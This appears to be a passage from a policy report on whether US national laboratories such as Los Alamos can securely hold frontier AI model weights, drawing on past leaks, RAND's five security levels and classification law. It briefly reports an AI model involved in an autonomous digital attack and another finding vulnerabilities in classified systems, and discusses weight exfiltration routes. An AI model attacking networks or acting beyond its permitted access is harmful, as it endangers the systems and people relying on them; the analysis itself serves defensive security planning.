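This changes if a laboratory trains a model on its own secrets. Vox reported that data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is now training material for AI. The weights of a model trained on such data could hold secrets from many projects in one place, as the emergency team's hard drives did in 2000. A user might also learn secrets they have no need to know by asking the model, and guarding the weights would not prevent that.

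### Which past failures could recur

Some of the old methods of leaking secrets would not work on model weights. Peter Lee answered Chinese scientists' questions from memory, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. People can still remember how a model was built, though. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, found that such know-how is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. A laboratory that helped a company develop its models would have to protect this knowledge too.

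Wen Ho Lee's method worked because the computer accepted the label he typed without checking it. A limit on how much data can leave the machine holding the weights would stop that method regardless of the label. OpenAI puts the number of scientists at the national laboratories at about 15,000. If each received 400 kilobytes of text a day, more than most people could read, the total would be 6 gigabytes a day. Under a limit of that size, copying out 2 terabytes of weights would take about eleven months, and the version shrunk to 500 gigabytes would take nearly three.

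RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would badly hamper legitimate work without stopping thieves. The calculation supports the first group if the model produces only text. The second group has a better case if scientists use the model to generate large data sets, or if an administrator can raise the limit without anyone else's approval. Los Alamos would also have to follow up on the alerts, which it failed to do with Lee in 1993.

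Encryption would have made the drives that vanished in 2000 useless to a thief, and it would protect model weights on a stolen drive in the same way. It gives less protection on a running computer, which normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside protected hardware, so even the machine's administrator cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use.

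Diskless workstations with closed ports would block someone like the archivist who copied documents to a thumb drive in 2006. But they protect only the user's end. The weights are on a central server, and an administrator with access to it may be able to attach a drive or take away a backup. For theft of the weights, these few administrators are therefore a greater concern than the thousands of scientists who use the model. The two-person rule that inspectors suggested for high-capacity media in 2000 would be much easier to apply to such a small group.

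Poor record-keeping could do as much damage with AI models as it has in the past. The drives in OpenAI's briefcases were copies too, and somebody had to return them, lock them up or destroy them in front of a witness. Backups and superseded versions are further copies to track. A laboratory can reliably count a small number of copies, but only if it records each one.

Unlike a tape or a disk, the model itself may also be a risk to the network it runs on. Kelley reported that GPT-5.6 became available to agencies only weeks after one of OpenAI's advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. A model that can run programs on a classified network needs limits on what it may open and change, just as an employee does. The laboratories' long experience is with people who take files out, so it offers little guidance on limiting what a model does inside the network.

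### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study rates security for model weights by which attackers that security should stop. The study drew on interviews with security specialists from government, industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
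| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level includes the measures of the one below. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, a ban on unauthorised devices and confidential computing. SL5 calls for eight layers, a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with physical access, routine inspection of devices and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom two, and some doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

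*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with frontier AI companies and government partners, is an attempt to turn the highest security level, SL5, into requirements. Its first version concentrates on steps that take years, such as building facilities and buying hardware, so that SL5 remains achievable by 2028 or 2029. It bases its physical security rules on those for the secure rooms where officials handle intelligence.

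Running on a classified network gives Venado some of the features of SL5, including isolation from the internet and guards at the door, but does not put it at SL5. The hard drives disappeared in 2000 from a vault inside a restricted area, and GAO found weaknesses in the Los Alamos classified network in 2009. Researchers in New Mexico and California share Venado, so the isolated area is much larger than a single guarded room. RAND stressed that strength in one area does not compensate for a gap in another, so excellent fences do not make up for an open USB port.

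### Whether company weights are classified

Model weights do not become classified merely because their loss would be dangerous. Restricted Data covers nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, so a general-purpose model trained mostly on public text normally falls outside it. The other category, National Security Information, rests on Executive Order 13526, which lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The order ties control to the agency that originated the information. OpenAI created o3 and sold access to it, so a copy on a government computer would be hard to classify on those grounds alone.

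This could change in two ways. The government could commission a model, and the weights would then be information produced for the government. A laboratory could also train a company's model further on nuclear weapons data. The Atomic Energy Act protects such data no matter who produces it, so if the new weights could reveal it, officials would probably have to treat them as Restricted Data.

Under Part 824, the Department of Energy can fine contractors only for violations involving the security of classified information. The rule would not apply if someone stole an ordinary company model from an unclassified system at Oak Ridge. It offers more protection on Venado, because connecting an unapproved drive to a classified computer is a violation whatever the drive contains. But the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.25 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. A company that lends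 its weights to a laboratory would have to rely on its contract, not the fines, to make the laboratory careful.

The government can restrict a model without classifying it. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered the AI company Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A laboratory under a similar order would need to keep the model off any network open to foreign researchers, and the internal network at Los Alamos was open to them in 2008.

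### The case for laboratory custody

Supporters of government custody argue that private companies cannot defend themselves against a determined foreign state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, states that SL5 requires isolated facilities at secure locations and counterintelligence support that only a government can provide. It adds that companies will spend too little on security because they pay for each extra layer while the whole country benefits. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise want Washington to treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national responsibility.

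The weapons laboratories already have much of what they would need to hold frontier AI models. Their staff hold clearances, armed guards protect the sites, and counterintelligence officers look for foreign recruitment. They have also run classified supercomputers for decades. Their record of keeping outside hackers out of classified networks is better than the long list of lapses suggests, since most of the serious failures involved insiders, portable media or unclassified systems. A company would struggle to build all this quickly, even with plenty of money.

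But the arguments for using government facilities do not necessarily support using these laboratories. An intelligence agency could provide a secure building, or the government could send guards and counterintelligence officers to a company's site. The argument about incentives also applies to the companies that run the laboratories, which face small fines for security lapses and earn most of their fees for other work.

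Isolation does not guarantee safety either. An American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that the tool broke into almost all classified systems, but the official's account is more cautious and closer to the tests. The AP report does not identify the systems, so it is not evidence about Venado in particular. It does suggest that an attacker with a strong model and some way into a classified network would find more weaknesses than past inspections did.

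### An extra copy to guard

The strongest argument against storing weights at a laboratory is that it creates another copy to steal, which has little to do with the laboratory's record. RAND warned that good security around one copy is useless if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. When OpenAI delivered a copy of o3 to Los Alamos, it kept its own to serve customers, so a thief could target either one. An extra copy cannot make theft less likely, though it can be worth having for the research it makes possible.

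Holding a model at a laboratory could improve security only if the laboratory's copy replaced less secure copies. That might work for a model that a company had decided not to release, because the company would not need to run it on internet-connected servers. The company's engineers would still need to study and improve the model. They would have to obtain clearances, work at the laboratory's secured site and accept slower research, and each of them would be another person to monitor. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this kind, which greatly reduce productivity and collaboration.

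Besides the risk of theft, dependence on a laboratory carries the risk of a shutdown. The 2004 stand-down stopped classified computing at Los Alamos for about two months. A similar shutdown today could cut off researchers at three laboratories from the model they share. Managers might therefore hesitate to order a shutdown even if they suspected a real loss.

### The Inspector General's warning on AI

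The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy*, published on 17 December 2025, lists AI among the department's main challenges. The Inspector General called for a comprehensive framework to govern how the department develops and uses AI, with common standards across the laboratories. Officials said they were working on a strategy and compliance plan that would cover security.

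The passages on computer security are more worrying for anyone who might entrust model weights to a laboratory. The department has no central organisation to oversee cyber risks across its sites or collect data on them in real time. Some contractors still measure their defences against outdated requirements. Some sites take direction from their local federal office but not from the department's chief information officer, whose demands they regard as orders without funding. The department also lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025.

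These observations are general. The Inspector General did not examine Venado or report that anyone had mishandled a model. Local control may suit a single, carefully guarded machine, but it becomes a problem when several laboratories hold the same weights, because a thief can steal them from whichever laboratory protects them worst. Baker and Hamilton's review in 2000 also complained about unclear lines of authority.

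### Unequal public records

The laboratories are hard to compare with AI companies because far more is known about the laboratories' failures. Inspectors, auditors and congressional committees have examined the laboratories for decades and published much of what they found. Los Alamos has to report a missing disk to the government, while an AI company that found an unexplained copy of its model weights might not tell anyone outside the company.

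The limited public evidence about AI companies' security is not reassuring. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA model spread online in 2023 after Meta gave the weights to approved outside researchers. The chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, said in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked its model. Both companies had shared copies with outsiders, as OpenAI did with Los Alamos, and neither leak seems to have started on the developer's own systems. In an undated talk called *Security*, the AI security researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4. She said that this was her own estimate and that the companies do not publish such information. At those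 levels, a company could expect to stop many criminals but not a major state.

Government oversight of the companies has not filled the gap. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, says that AI developers police themselves and that outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong. It would have the national laboratories help define hazard levels for AI models, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside the companies.

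The laboratories' longer list of lapses is therefore poor evidence that they are less secure than AI companies. Their record does show particular weaknesses, such as unrecorded copies and administrators with too much access, that a company can ask about before it hands over weights. The government could make the comparison fairer by having the same team try to steal a dummy set of weights from a laboratory and from a company, and reporting how far the team got at each.
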